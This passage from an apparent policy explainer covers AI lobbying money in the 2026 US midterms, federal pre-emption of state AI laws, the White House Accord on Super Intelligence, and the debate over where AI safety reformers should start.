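Most of the election money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light national rules instead of state ones, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the group's funds at $125 million. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to fight state AI rules. On the other side, Public First supports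 candidates who want stricter rules. Its affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relies on Public First's own numbers for the group's spending.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
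| Candidates it backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The June primary in Manhattan is more informative. Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponent. One race can't show that the money decided the result, but state legislators might see sponsoring a similar bill as a political risk.

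The victory also brought setbacks for the winners. So many OpenAI employees objected that Brockman abandoned a further $25 million donation. In November, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

Money is more useful for blocking laws than for passing them, because a federal bill has to pass the House and the Senate and then avoid a veto, and opponents need to stop it at only one of these steps.

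### Can Washington override the states?

Companies that can't stop a state law may ask Congress to override it, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The Trump administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflicted. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor an agency has the power to override state laws this way, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

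Even if Butler is right about the law, the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to weaken a state law. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 before any court had ruled on challenges from SpaceXAI and the Justice Department. According to EPIC, the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements.

The industry mainly argues that companies can't follow 50 sets of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, gives the example of online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion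 by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects, on its own assumptions, from faster adoption of AI.

Conflicting state rules are a bigger problem for a small company that sells in every state than for frontier developers, since California and New York impose similar safety duties on the same few companies.

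Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in June 2026. Their proposal, now called the FRONTIER Act, would set federal safety duties and pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah with his own AI bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

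After the election, Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed. If that law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which full pre-emption would cancel. The industry would not get the single national rulebook it wants.

### The race with China and the White House accord

Trump's main reason for avoiding strict rules is competition with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said in September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, and he added that there would probably be no second place. If American developers stopped for two years while Chinese developers continued, the United States could lose its lead and have little influence over how the most capable models were built.

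This is a serious argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker one against a duty to report incidents, which hardly slows anyone down. The administration has also been willing to accept some risk of helping China. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document asks each company for four things:

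- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, it relies entirely on persuasion. State prosecutors might supply a penalty later if they win their deception suits against OpenAI.

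The signatories and their host drew different conclusions from the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text allows that laws might follow. If most politicians come to share Sacks's view, the accord could make a binding law seem unnecessary and therefore less likely.

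### The 2026 elections and the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues report margins of 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A Republican lobbyist quoted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) said the "beat China" message "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it.

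The election was not a referendum on AI, however. Voters can call several issues major, and hardly any New Yorkers had named data centres as the most important issue in their governor's race. Frontier's *After the 2026 Election, AI Enters the Age of Operating Accountability* (2026), an analyst's blog post, cautions that the results show who won but not how much any single issue contributed.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need 11 Senate Republicans and about 31 House Republicans, if everyone voted. Democrats also disagree about who should lead the work on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

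The main proposals use almost every lever.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophes |
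| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into systems |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, as revised | Permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Protect other electricity customers from the costs of data centres |

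The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce a much clearer legal basis for an emergency order than it had for its letter about Fable 5. It would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. But Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with her stricter version without Obernolte, which would leave her with fewer Republican votes.

Rules on chips and electricity seem more likely to pass soon. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73–25 to advance the bill on electricity costs. Voters' anger about data centres has therefore produced bipartisan votes on electricity costs more readily than on model safety.

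### Where should reformers start?

Reformers who want to start with compute controls argue that the work can't wait, because chips with built-in controls would take years to become common. Officials can also count chips themselves, while a safety law without any control over hardware depends largely on what developers choose to report.

Supporters of starting with law answer that counting chips doesn't make developers careful. A statute can require tests, protect whistleblowers and cover a company's internal use of its models, whether it owns its data centres or rents them. Legislators can also act quickly when they want to, as California did in the year after Newsom's veto. Compute controls on domestic companies would need a statute anyway.

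People who put public mobilisation first argue that a law is only as strong as its support among voters. Lobbyists do best on technical questions that few people follow. SB 53, for example, lost its audit requirements within one summer. Money matters less when voters care enough about an issue. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said in comments reported by NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI spending.

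The case for starting with developers is that they know their models best and can act within days. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, though no law required it. Each fears that a rival will overtake it during a longer pause, so an agreement on pace among all the leading companies could make them willing to slow down more than any would alone. Such an agreement would not need 60 votes in the Senate, though competition law might obstruct it.

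Much of this dispute is about facts, and some of them are possible to check.

| Starting points | What they disagree about | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compute or law | Can officials verify what developers report without controls on hardware? | Cloud records could help, but nobody has tested them against determined cheats |
| Compute or the public | Will officials enforce chip rules that few voters follow? | Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed only after a public scandal |
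| Compute or coordination | Would developers notice if one of them secretly broke an agreement? | No such agreement exists yet |
| Law or the public | Can expert campaigners win strong laws without a mass movement? | They won SB 53, but without audits or any power to stop a release |
| Law or coordination | Do developers keep costly promises when rivals could gain from it? | Two paused some training, but Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause |
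| The public or coordination | Will developers accept real limits before voters threaten them with worse? | They signed the accord five weeks before the election, when the threat was already visible |

### Do large developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

Starting with law or with coordination would give large developers much influence over the rules, and critics suspect their motives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models with published weights erode their commercial advantage. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to get regulations that would damage startups. Regulation would burden startups more than large developers because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $5 million compliance bill would take 5% of revenue from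 a company with $100 million in sales, but about 0.01% from one with $35 billion.

Amodei replied that month that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main duties, and that startups were among the company's most important customers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the law's revenue threshold as a way to target the largest companies. Other large developers have mostly fought state rules, which suggests they don't expect to profit from them.

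The reply is convincing for SB 53 but doesn't cover every rule. A rule requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would be easy for Anthropic to follow, because it keeps its weights private, but impossible for a company that lets people download its weights, unless the law exempted those copies. How officials write the rules also matters. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed frontier regulation with officials at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. They could not check whether their larger competitors had asked for rules that only large companies could afford to follow.
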